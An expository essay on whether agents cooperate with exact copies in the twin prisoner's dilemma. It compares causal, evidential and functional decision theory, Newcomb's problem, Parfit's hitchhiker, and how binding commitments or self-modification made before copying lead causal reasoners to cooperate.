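# Does cooperation with copies depend on the ability to self-modify?

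## Why do theories of rational choice disagree about cooperating with a copy?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists and political scientists use the game to study how self-interest can undermine the common good. Decision theorists, who study what makes a single agent's choice rational, use it to ask what a player should do when the other player is a copy of itself, so that both are certain to make the same choice. Theories that agree about nearly every everyday decision disagree about this one.

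In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its copy play one round and cannot communicate. Each knows that the other is its copy, and each wants only a high payoff for itself. The payoffs below, in units of whatever the agent values, come from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which used them for a game between two identical deterministic agents.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
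|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 each | agent 0, copy 3 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 3, copy 0 | 1 each |

We can read the table as a choice between giving the other player 2 units (cooperating) and taking 1 unit for oneself (defecting).

A copy (or twin) is an agent that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs as another, with no causal link between their choices. The same procedure means the same goals, beliefs and way of weighing them. The same inputs means that both agents observe the same things. If one saw a red light and the other a green one, they might respond differently even if the copying was perfect. A copy need not be made of the same material as the original. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, counted an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus as possible replicas of a person. Human twins,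 who are not copies in this sense, cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, nothing suggests that they do so because of the arguments that follow.

### Three ways of weighing the choice

Most decision theorists accept that a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the highest total. Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Here the agent is uncertain about the copy's move, so the answer depends on how likely the agent should think the copy is to cooperate if the agent cooperates, and how likely if the agent defects.

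Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does in its room affects the copy, so it uses the same probability p that the copy cooperates when evaluating either act. Cooperating is worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is 2p. Defecting is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more for every value of p. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

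Soares and Fallenstein explain the step that holds p fixed with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts every arrow leading into the node for its own action, sets that node to "cooperate" or "defect", and follows the remaining arrows forward. No arrow leads from the agent's node to the copy's, so the copy's node keeps the same probability. The program that produces both actions is upstream of the cut, so the comparison leaves out its link to the agent's action.

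Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it. An exact copy cooperates with probability 1 if the agent cooperates and with probability 0 if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, and defecting is worth 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so two evidential reasoners cooperate and get 2 each. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the contrast between evidential and causal decision theory in 1978, held that the evidential sum measures only how welcome the news of an act would be, while the causal sum measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* applies their distinction to the twins and calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious".

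Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third rule. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results, taking into account everything that computes the same function. A decision function takes beliefs and goals and returns an act, and an agent and its copy both compute the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Likewise, an FDT agent that supposes its function returns "defect" must suppose that the copy defects too. The agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates.

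The functional reasoner gets the same numbers as the evidential reasoner, but for different reasons. The two disagree in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard version of evidential theory, an evidential reasoner abstains, because choosing to smoke would be evidence that it will get cancer. Causal and functional reasoners both smoke. The functional reasoner considers what would change if its decision function returned a different answer. The risk of cancer would stay the same, because the lesion neither computes that function nor contains a model of it, whereas a copy's choice would change because the copy computes the same function.

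### Superrationality

An informal precursor of the idea behind FDT appears in *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985), a group of essays first published in *Scientific American*. Hofstadter invited twenty friends by letter to play a game. Each friend telephoned him with a single move, which counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector matched with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

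Hofstadter thought the friends should cooperate because every rational thinker must accept a valid argument. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating. If reasoning alone settles the players' choice, they will all choose the same way, so the only question is which shared choice is better for each of them. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so. Such players gain nothing by randomizing, because with the payoffs in the table, two copies that independently cooperate with probability q each expect 1 + q, which is greatest when q is 1.

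Fourteen of the twenty defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, reasoned causally that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' moves as settled. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

The experiment shows how much the argument depends on the premise that the players reason alike. Twenty bright friends do not share a decision procedure, so a player who expects them all to reach the same answer is making a risky guess. A player facing an exact copy doesn't have to guess, because the case stipulates that the two reason alike. Even then, a causal reasoner can accept everything Hofstadter wrote about long division and still argue that the answer both players will reach is to defect.

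### Newcomb's problem and Lewis's equivalence

Much of the argument about cooperating with copies began with Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) presented in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

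One-boxers reason that people who take one box almost always leave with a million. Two-boxers reason that the million is already there or not, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. Nozick saw the puzzle as a conflict between maximising expected utility and dominance, the principle that one should choose an act that does better than its rivals in every possible state of the world. He remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one.

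Lewis argued that this puzzle and the prisoner's dilemma are "one and the same problem". He began by turning the prisoners' rewards into boxes. Each prisoner can take a visible thousand dollars, and a prisoner who declines the thousand thereby causes the other to receive a million. Three facts then describe a prisoner's position:

1. He may take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. He may also receive a million, but nothing he does now has any effect on whether he will.
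3. He receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

The player in Newcomb's problem is in the same position except on the third point, because the million depends on a prediction that the player will leave the thousand.

Lewis removed this difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process that could be used to predict the choice. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of the player is put in a replica of the predicament to see whether it takes the thousand. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which his partner's choice takes the place of the prediction.

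The payoffs in the table have this form, with 1 unit in place of the thousand and 2 units in place of the million. Evidential and causal reasoners can disagree even if the replica is a poor one. By Lewis's calculation, they disagree whenever the agent's average confidence in a match exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This threshold is 0.5005 for the dollar amounts and 0.75 for the payoffs used here.

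Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have both argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ significantly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma notes. Their objection matters most for ordinary prisoners, who may know little about how their partners think. An exact copy fits Lewis's description of a perfect simulation, and arguments about Newcomb's problem apply to it with few changes.

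### The case for defecting

Lewis favoured taking both boxes, and favoured defection "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". His reason was dominance, since defecting brings 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a student who argues that he should not study because he will either pass the exam or fail it, and studying is wasted effort either way. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Causal theorists therefore use dominance reasoning only when the act does not influence the states in question, and they say the separate rooms guarantee this in the twin dilemma. Being certain that the copies will choose alike does not change their view. Even after both copies cooperate, causal theorists say that either would have received 3 by defecting.

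Cooperators nonetheless end up richer, and so do one-boxers, who ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is the smart choice. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a chance to take the million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational before they chose. Gibbard and Harper had already drawn the same conclusion, and James Joyce later defended a similar answer. A similar reply applies to the twin dilemma, although no one awards prizes there. An agent chooses between payoffs of 2 and 3 if its copy cooperates, and between 0 and 1 if its copy defects. On the causal view, the cooperator ends up richer because it has better options, even though it picks the worse of its two and the defector picks the better.

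A critic of taking both boxes has to do more than refute the dominance principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal version of that principle and offer counterexamples to it, but they still defend taking both boxes. They argue from a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value.

### The case for cooperating

Defenders of cooperation reply that the causal sum includes outcomes that cannot occur. Soares and Fallenstein grant that the two agents' actions are causally separate, but point out that they are logically connected, because two identical deterministic agents with the same inputs must do the same thing. Payoffs of 3 and 0 are therefore impossible, and the agent prefers the 2 it gets if both cooperate to the 1 it gets if both defect.

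This argument rules out too much, because a deterministic agent will perform only one act. If that act is cooperation, then mutual defection is as impossible as a lone defection, and an agent that excluded every impossible outcome would have nothing left to compare. Any theory of choice has to consider some things that will not happen, and the theories disagree about which ones. Soares and Fallenstein recognise this difficulty and think decision theory needs a satisfactory account of counterfactual reasoning, which did not exist when they wrote. FDT is one attempt at such an account, in which the reasoner varies the output of the function and everything that computes the function varies with it.

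Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They agree that some problems are unfair. For example, a predictor might pay only agents who always pick the first option in alphabetical order, and that wouldn't make alphabetical choice rational. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what agents will do, not to how they decide, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

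Lewis conceded that his reply could not move a committed one-boxer. To show that the reply favored neither side, he tried to construct a predictor who rewards whatever is irrational by evidential standards, leaving evidential reasoners poor. The case is contradictory, because once the predictor has convincingly announced that a choice will bring a million, that choice becomes evidentially rational. Evidential reasoners therefore cannot knowingly lose a fortune through their own rationality, as causal reasoners can. They can consistently go on treating the winnings as proof that one-boxing is rational, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

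The two sides can disagree about the right choice even when they agree about what would have happened. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a character called Erica takes one box and then admits to her friend Chloe that she would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both, but she still thinks she chose correctly. More facts about the boxes or the copy would not settle the disagreement.

### Two theses about what cooperation requires

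Both camps recommend making a binding commitment to take one box if it takes effect before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal reasoner such a commitment. The causal reasoner would readily accept, because the commitment gives it a much better chance of getting the million. It would refuse a similar commitment not to smoke in the lesion case, because that would not improve its chances of survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar way to reconcile the two sides, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even if taking one box remains irrational when the time comes.

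Suppose an agent can irrevocably commit to a later choice before it is copied. The copy then inherits the commitment. If the agent commits to cooperating, it causes both later players to cooperate, and each receives 2 instead of 1. A causal reasoner can therefore justify the commitment by its own rule, without treating its choice as evidence.

There are two theses about what copies need in order to cooperate. The first is that they need a special theory of choice. On this view, an agent has a reason to cooperate only if it follows EDT, FDT or a relative such as updateless decision theory, under which an agent keeps to the policy that looked best before its observations. The second is that they need only the ability to precommit. On this view, an ordinary causal reasoner that can bind or rewrite itself in time will cooperate with its copies, and the dispute over rational choice makes little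 difference to what such agents do.

The second thesis is attractive because it requires few assumptions. Its supporters can keep the dominance argument, leave Lewis's standoff unresolved, and rely on the advice everyone in the debate already gives, which is to bind oneself while there is still time. The deadline for doing so is a separate question. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if someone can change an agent's code after the copying but before the choice, a causal reasoner is right to recommend reprogramming that agent to defect.

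## What does it mean for an agent to bind or modify itself?

Decision theorists use "precommitment" for several things that work differently. An agent may plan to cooperate with its copy, which means forming an intention now about a later choice. It may resolve to cooperate, which adds a determination to carry out the plan even if it later sees reason not to. It may restrict itself physically, for example by disabling the button for defecting. Or it may rewrite the rule by which it will decide. A plan leaves the later choice open, so it doesn't help a causal reasoner in the cases where a commitment would help.

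### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger, who might take him home for a large reward on arrival. Parfit supposed that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break a promise to pay. The stranger knows this too, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

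In Yudkowsky and Soares's deadlier version, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, the agent must pay $1,000 on reaching the city, and being left to die is as bad for it as losing $1 million. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often, an agent that is certain to pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An agent that promises but is certain not to pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Yet a causal reasoner that reaches the city will not pay, because the ride is over and paying can only cost it money. An evidential reasoner will not pay either, because by then it knows that it is safe.

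Parfit argued that the hitchhiker cannot decide, while still in the desert, to pay, because he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. To make that decision, he would already have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests, which the person in the example does not believe.

An agent that expects to be copied has the same difficulty. It can tell itself that it will cooperate, and its copy will remember having said so. But once the game begins, the dominance argument for defecting applies to each of them. A causal reasoner foresees this, so it cannot sincerely plan to cooperate.

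Some philosophers give plans more force. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, describes a modern Ulysses who wants to go home to dinner but expects to change his mind when his friends call to him from a bar. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Verbeek argues that a decision made in advance can make it irrational, though not impossible, for Ulysses to go in, because he distrusts the judgement he will make at the last minute. Verbeek contrasts him with an 11-year-old boy who finds girls "yucky" but expects not to at sixteen. The boy has no reason to distrust his later judgement, so he should not commit himself now.

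A causal reasoner in the desert is more like the boy than like Ulysses. It expects to reason correctly, by its own standards, when it is in the city, and its goals don't change. Verbeek's argument therefore gives it no reason to stick to a plan to pay.

### Extra acts or extra willpower

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two ways of understanding an agent that can bind itself. On the first, the agent has extra acts available, each leading directly to the outcome that some course of action would have produced. On the second, it has extra willpower and always does what it has planned.

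Willpower alone does nothing for an agent that always follows causal or evidential decision theory. It needs no willpower to carry out a plan that agrees with the theory at every step, and it won't carry out a plan that departs from the theory at any step. A hitchhiker who follows causal decision theory keeps the $1,000 even with an iron will. Meacham notes that one could also describe an iron will as the power to make a decision that leads directly to the planned outcome. But that power gives the agent an extra act, so this case belongs under the other reading.

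Meacham defines the extra acts using decision trees and comprehensive strategies. A decision tree is a diagram that branches wherever the agent has a choice, and a comprehensive strategy is a policy that names an act for every decision problem the agent could meet. The binding closure of a tree is the same tree with new acts added at each choice point, one for every such policy. Choosing a new act takes the agent to the end of the tree, with the outcome it would have reached by following the policy from that point on. Meacham also allows partial commitments, which fix some later choices and leave the rest open. These remove branches from the tree instead of skipping to its end.

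In the hitchhiker's decision tree, the binding closure adds an act in the desert, after which the hitchhiker gets a ride into the city and pays $1,000. A causal reasoner chooses this act. A binding commitment to cooperate is the same kind of added act for an agent about to be copied. The agent weighs acts as it did before, but it has a better one to choose.

### Satan's Apple

Binding can be valuable even when nobody is predicting or copying the agent. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a case where Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and losing the Garden is worth −10. Satan speeds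 up his offers and finishes within two minutes.

Suppose Eve is sure that taking the first piece will not affect her later choices. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will lose the Garden anyway and is better off with the extra 1/2. If she is going to take only finitely many others, she gains 1/2 from the first piece and still keeps the Garden. So she takes it. The same argument applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

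If Eve can bind herself at the start to take the first ten pieces and no more, she gets 1 − 1/1024, or about 0.999, and stays in the Garden. Committing to one more piece would always be slightly better, so she has no best commitment, but any large number will do. A provisional plan doesn't help her, because even if she plans to stop after a million pieces, she will still find the next one worth taking when Satan offers it.

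The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that even a binding act has to be extraordinarily reliable here. If Eve retains an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, she is practically certain to accept infinitely many. The twin dilemma requires less reliability, since a commitment that each copy independently keeps 90% of the time is still worth 1.9 to each.

Arntzenius and colleagues also replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers, who sit in separate cubicles and each decide about one piece on her behalf. If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, refusing his piece will make him more confident that they are refusing theirs. An evidential reasoner would treat this as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and do not, so they accept that Eve will lose the Garden if her advisers are perfectly rational. The advisers are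 in much the same position as copies, except that they all want the same outcome. Eve has one advantage over them, because a person can sometimes influence her later selves, and binding is the extreme form of that influence.

### What happens to the later choice

An agent that has bound itself has nothing left to decide when the time comes to act. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares it to an automaton that carries out a plan without consulting its information or goals. On his view, an agent cannot rationally decide to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but a rational agent may end up taking one box because it bound itself earlier. A causal theorist can describe bound copies in the same way. Both cooperate, but this doesn't show that either has a reason to cooperate at the moment of acting.

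An agent can gain by having fewer options if it would not ignore the bad ones. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains why the causal hitchhiker can't just ignore the option of keeping the money. The hitchhiker and the driver both know that the hitchhiker would take that option, so the hitchhiker has to remove it.

Schwarz's automaton describes physical restriction well, but an agent that rewrites its decision rule may still deliberate. In an example from Parfit, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats and torture can no longer move him, so the robber has little to gain by staying. The man still makes choices, but he makes them badly. Parfit held that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but that the man's later acts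 are still irrational. A causal theorist can likewise say that an agent is rational to rewrite itself to cooperate, but that its later cooperation is irrational.

### Self-modification and successors

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) present a simple formal model of self-modification in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. The names could be computer programs. An agent that names its current policy every time never modifies itself. Learning alone doesn't count as self-modification either, because a single policy can prescribe different acts after different experiences.

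In a parallel model, the agent picks its next utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome, and its acts follow from that. Either change could make a causal reasoner cooperate with its copy. Suppose it keeps causal decision theory but comes to value the sum of the two players' payoffs. Cooperating is then worth 4 if the copy cooperates and 3 if it defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2 in the same two cases. The dominance argument therefore now favours cooperating instead of defecting.

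We can also drop the idea of self-modification and say that an agent only ever creates another agent and shuts itself down. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, supports this view. Such an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, and building a successor with the same goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals the same.

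On this view, a causal reasoner needs no special faculty to change its decision rule. It evaluates building a successor by its effects, as it would any other act, whether the successor is a simple cooperating machine or Son of CDT, the rule a causal reasoner would install if it could install any rule. Shutting itself down matters as much as building the successor, because an agent that stays in control until the game is over will defect, however cooperative a successor it has designed. The successor also has to do what its builder wanted. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a hard problem when the successor is more capable than its builder, but a successor that only has to press "cooperate" once is easy to check.

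### Conditional and unconditional commitments

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates "hard" commitment devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which change incentives, for example by attaching a penalty. In the twin dilemma, a causal reasoner gains 1 by defecting, so any guaranteed penalty greater than 1 for defecting would make it cooperate.

Commitments can also be unconditional or conditional. If one player commits unconditionally to cooperate with a stranger in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the other still does best by defecting. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) confirms that no unilateral commitment of this kind leads to mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation becomes stable if each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does so too. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) found that in two-player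 games conditional commitments can support any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

An agent that commits to cooperating before it is copied does not need to make that commitment conditional, because its copy inherits it. It would need a condition only if it might meet someone other than its copy, who could exploit its unconditional cooperation. Conditional commitments are more demanding because each player has to know what the other has committed to, perhaps by reading the other's code.

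A commitment can also be conditional on an event. The hitchhiker, for example, needs to commit to paying if the driver takes it to the city. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a similar example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into both boxes. A causal or evidential reasoner expects $11,000 in this game, but $990,010 if it can bind itself beforehand to take one box whenever it sees the million.

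### One known problem or every problem

In all these examples the agent knows what problem is coming. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposes that people commit to taking one box even if they don't know whether they will ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts that binding makes sense when the agent knows about the problem before the prediction, but he argues against Spohn's broader advice with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon again offers a visible $1,000 and an opaque box, but puts the million in the opaque box only if the player would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so people committed to one-boxing in the original get $1,000 and people committed to two-boxing get $1,001,000.

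A reader of Schwarz's essay objected that people face situations like Newcomb's problem all the time, whenever others decide whether to trust them, but hardly ever meet vengeful demons. Schwarz doubted that the everyday cases are so common, given how much people care about integrity, reputation and each other. The reader is still partly right, because an agent that has to choose a disposition in advance should weigh problems by how likely it is to meet them. That likelihood depends on the agent's world, and Schwarz is right that reasoning about Newcomb's problem alone cannot determine it.

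The most general commitment is to act, in any situation, as one would have wished to be bound to act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows that this requires an agent both to choose a decision rule instead of a single act and to evaluate that rule without taking its observations into account. An agent could install such a rule in itself ahead of time. Causal theorists and defenders of FDT disagree about whether it should follow the rule if it never installed it.

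### Can people bind themselves?

People can avoid a bar by taking a different route home, but philosophers disagree about whether they can bind themselves just by making a decision. Verbeek reports that the social theorist Jon Elster thought they could not, and recommended external devices that remove the tempting option. The philosopher Scott Shapiro holds that a genuine decision also removes that option, because it settles the matter. Verbeek replies that this would make deciding a complete cure for weakness of will. It would also mean that nobody could rationally decide to do something and then fail to do it, which people plainly do.

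Parfit's view was less absolute. He thought people can change their motives over time by forming habits, changing jobs, reading certain books or having children. He thought it was harder for people to change their beliefs about what is rational merely because they would benefit from the change. He suggested that this might require hypnotists, who would also have to make their clients forget why they had come.

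These limits may not matter to a theory of ideal agents. Schwarz reads Arntzenius and colleagues as concluding that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind itself, and he has some sympathy with that conclusion. Their own wording is weaker, since they deny that lacking this ability is a failure of rationality and say that agents without it may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

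Meacham rejects the principle that bad results don't count against a theory of choice if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He points out that omniscience would also be useful, yet nobody excuses a theory's bad advice to ordinary agents on the grounds that omniscient agents would do better. Letting the agent bind itself changes the decision problem, and a good result in the new problem does not improve the theory's answer to the original one. His objection applies directly to the twin dilemma, where an agent that learns of the game only after being copied has no earlier commitment to rely on.

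## When does self-modification lead a causal reasoner to cooperate with its copies?

A causal reasoner judges a change to its own decision rule by what the change will cause, so the order of events matters. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a causal reasoner has a chance to modify itself at time 1 and someone copies it at time 2. At time 3 each of the two resulting agents has a chance to modify itself, and at time 4 they play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

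### Before and after the copying

At time 1 there is only one agent, and both players will inherit whatever rule it adopts. A rule of cooperating with its copy would be a common cause of both players' choices, so the agent can count the other player's cooperation as an effect of adopting the rule. The agent gets 2 if it adopts the rule, compared with 1 if it remains a causal reasoner. It therefore adopts the rule, and would give up anything less than 1 unit of payoff to do so.

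Suppose instead that the agent misses this chance. At time 3 there are two causal reasoners, and each can change only itself. Neither agent's modification affects the probability p that the other cooperates, so the argument for defecting in the game is also an argument against modifying itself to cooperate. Neither changes, so both defect and get 1. Either would give up some of its payoff to stop someone from making it cooperate.

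The third row of the table covers a player whose partner has already committed itself to cooperating.

| When the chance comes | Players the change affects | Payoff from a rule of cooperating | Payoff from a rule of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | both | 2 | 1 |
| After the copying | one | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| After the copying, with a committed partner | one | 2 | 3 |

The last row also applies to an outsider who can reprogram only one player after the copying. The outsider should make that player defect. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the players themselves are in a different situation, because if one modifies itself, the other will too.

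The same row shows why a commitment made at time 1 has to cover the chance to self-modify at time 3. Suppose the agent installs a cooperative rule for playing the game but leaves a causal reasoner in charge of its code. After the copying, each player's causal reasoner will see that it can get 3 instead of 2 by switching back to defection, so both will switch and get 1.

Soares and Fallenstein object that a causal reasoner has the same preferences at both times, yet favours cooperation at time 1 and defection at time 3. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) sets out a reply on the causal theorist's behalf. Ulysses has his men tie him to the mast because he expects to want something different once he hears the Sirens, whereas a causal reasoner expects no such change. It commits itself early to influence another player, and declines to do so later because it no longer has that influence.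 According to this reply, the reversal is an illusion because the same decision has different effects at different times.

Yudkowsky does not accept this reply, because people who take one box in Newcomb's problem get the same result whether they decided in advance or on the spot. Likewise, copies that cooperate get 2 each no matter when they decide to. A causal theorist can agree about the payoffs and still insist that only the early decision caused the good result. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that their theory gives different advice at different times and consider this rational.

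### Which moment counts

Causal graphs of these problems usually include the agent's act but not the decision theory that produces it. Sjölander (2026) adds a variable for the decision theory in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. In the model of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this variable to the prediction, so changing the decision theory can change the prediction, while changing only the act cannot.

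An agent that can modify itself may follow different rules at different times, so a graph of the copying case needs a separate variable for the rule at each time. Arrows run from the rule at time 1 to each player's rule at time 3, and from each player's rule at time 3 to that player's choice. No arrow runs from one player's rule at time 3 to the other player's choice.

A commitment is useful only if the agent makes it before the other player's last information about the agent is collected, which may be well before the other player exists. Suppose a technician scans the agent at noon and builds a copy from the scan at midnight. If the agent modifies itself at six in the evening, the copy will still have the old rule. In Newcomb's problem, the player must likewise commit before the predictor last observes them, even if the predictor fills the box much later.

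An agent may already be thinking about the game when it is copied, and both copies would then inherit any conclusion it had reached. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) requires that players in Newcomb's problem have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because their earlier thoughts might have influenced the prediction. But Neal also leaves players free to reconsider, and a causal reasoner that reconsiders after being copied will find the argument for defecting as strong as before. Deciding to cooperate before the copying therefore helps only if the decision is binding.

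### When the agent doesn't know the time

An agent might not know whether the copying has already happened. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) describes a similar uncertainty. About half the time, the predictor fills the opaque box before the player chooses, as usual. Otherwise, the predictor waits to see the choice and puts in the million only if the player took only that box.

A causal reasoner who knew nothing more would take one box. Doing so earns $999,000 more than taking both if the predictor is waiting and $1,000 less if not, for an average gain of $499,000. Bostrom makes the problem harder by adding a second reliable predictor, who announces that either the player will take both boxes and the first predictor is waiting, or the player will take one box and the first predictor has already acted. Whichever choice a causal reasoner expects to make, it now has a reason to make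 the other.

The same kind of calculation, without the second predictor, works for copies. Let q be the agent's probability that the copying has not happened yet. Suppose the agent has a single chance, now, to commit unconditionally to cooperating, and that any copy that has not committed will defect.

- If the copying is still to come, both players will inherit the commitment and the agent will get 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1.
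- If the copying has already happened, the commitment changes only the agent's own choice. The agent expects 2p instead of 2p + 1, a loss of 1 whatever the existing copy does.

The expected gain is q × 1 − (1 − q) × 1, which is 2q − 1. A causal reasoner therefore commits itself if it thinks the chance that the copying hasn't happened yet is above 50%. For example, the expected gain is 0.2 at q = 0.6 and −0.2 at q = 0.4.

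In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a much smaller probability is enough to justify committing to take one box. The commitment gains $999,000 if the predictor has yet to examine the player and loses $1,000 if it already has. If q is the probability that the examination is still to come, the expected gain is 999,000q − 1,000(1 − q), or 1,000,000q − 1,000 dollars, which is positive whenever q is greater than 0.001.

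The two thresholds differ only because the stakes differ. In both problems, the agent gives up a small sure benefit c for a larger benefit b, which the commitment secures only if it comes in time. If the probability of that is q, the expected gain is qb − c, so the threshold for q is c/b. This is 1/2 when an agent gives up 1 unit to secure 2, and 1/1,000 when it gives up a thousand dollars to secure a million. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of the twin dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each, mutual defection pays $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000. There, the threshold for copies is also 1/1,000.

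The ratio c/b is r in Lewis's comparison of evidential and causal reasoners. If the predictor is right with probability R whatever the player does, the threshold for q becomes r/(2R − 1). For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this is about 0.00102. If the player is certain that the examination is still to come, then q is 1, and committing to one box raises the player's expected winnings whenever R exceeds (1 + r)/2. Lewis found that evidential reasoners take one box above the same accuracy. A causal reasoner who is certain that the examination is still to come therefore commits to one box in exactly the cases where an evidential reasoner would take one box without a commitment.

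Copies that already exist can benefit from not knowing whether the copying has happened. Suppose it is over, but both agents think there is a 60% chance that it is still to come. Each commits itself to prepare for a future copying, not to influence the other existing copy. They both cooperate, and each gets 2. If they had known beforehand that the copying was over, both would have defected and received 1.

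An agent that expects to learn the date of the copying before it plays can do better than commit unconditionally. It can commit to cooperating only if the copying came after the commitment. The agent loses nothing if the commitment comes too late, so the commitment is worth making for any q above zero. The full rule a causal reasoner would install in itself depends on dates in a similar way.

### The common ancestor

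In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) studies how agents should choose when they may have duplicates. He imagines a mystical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with one another. Armstrong thinks a causal reasoner among a group of separate agents would clearly refuse the brand. But if the agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want them all to take every brand of this kind they could get. No such brand exists, but Armstrong notes that agents who can precommit can cooperate in the same way.

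The original agent at time 1 is such an ancestor, and the players at time 3 are its descendants. They disagree about the brand because the ancestor can give it to both players, while each descendant can only take it for itself. Armstrong's claim that a causal reasoner would refuse the brand depends on the agents having no contact. If other bearers could detect the brand and cooperated in response, a causal reasoner would have an ordinary reason to take it.

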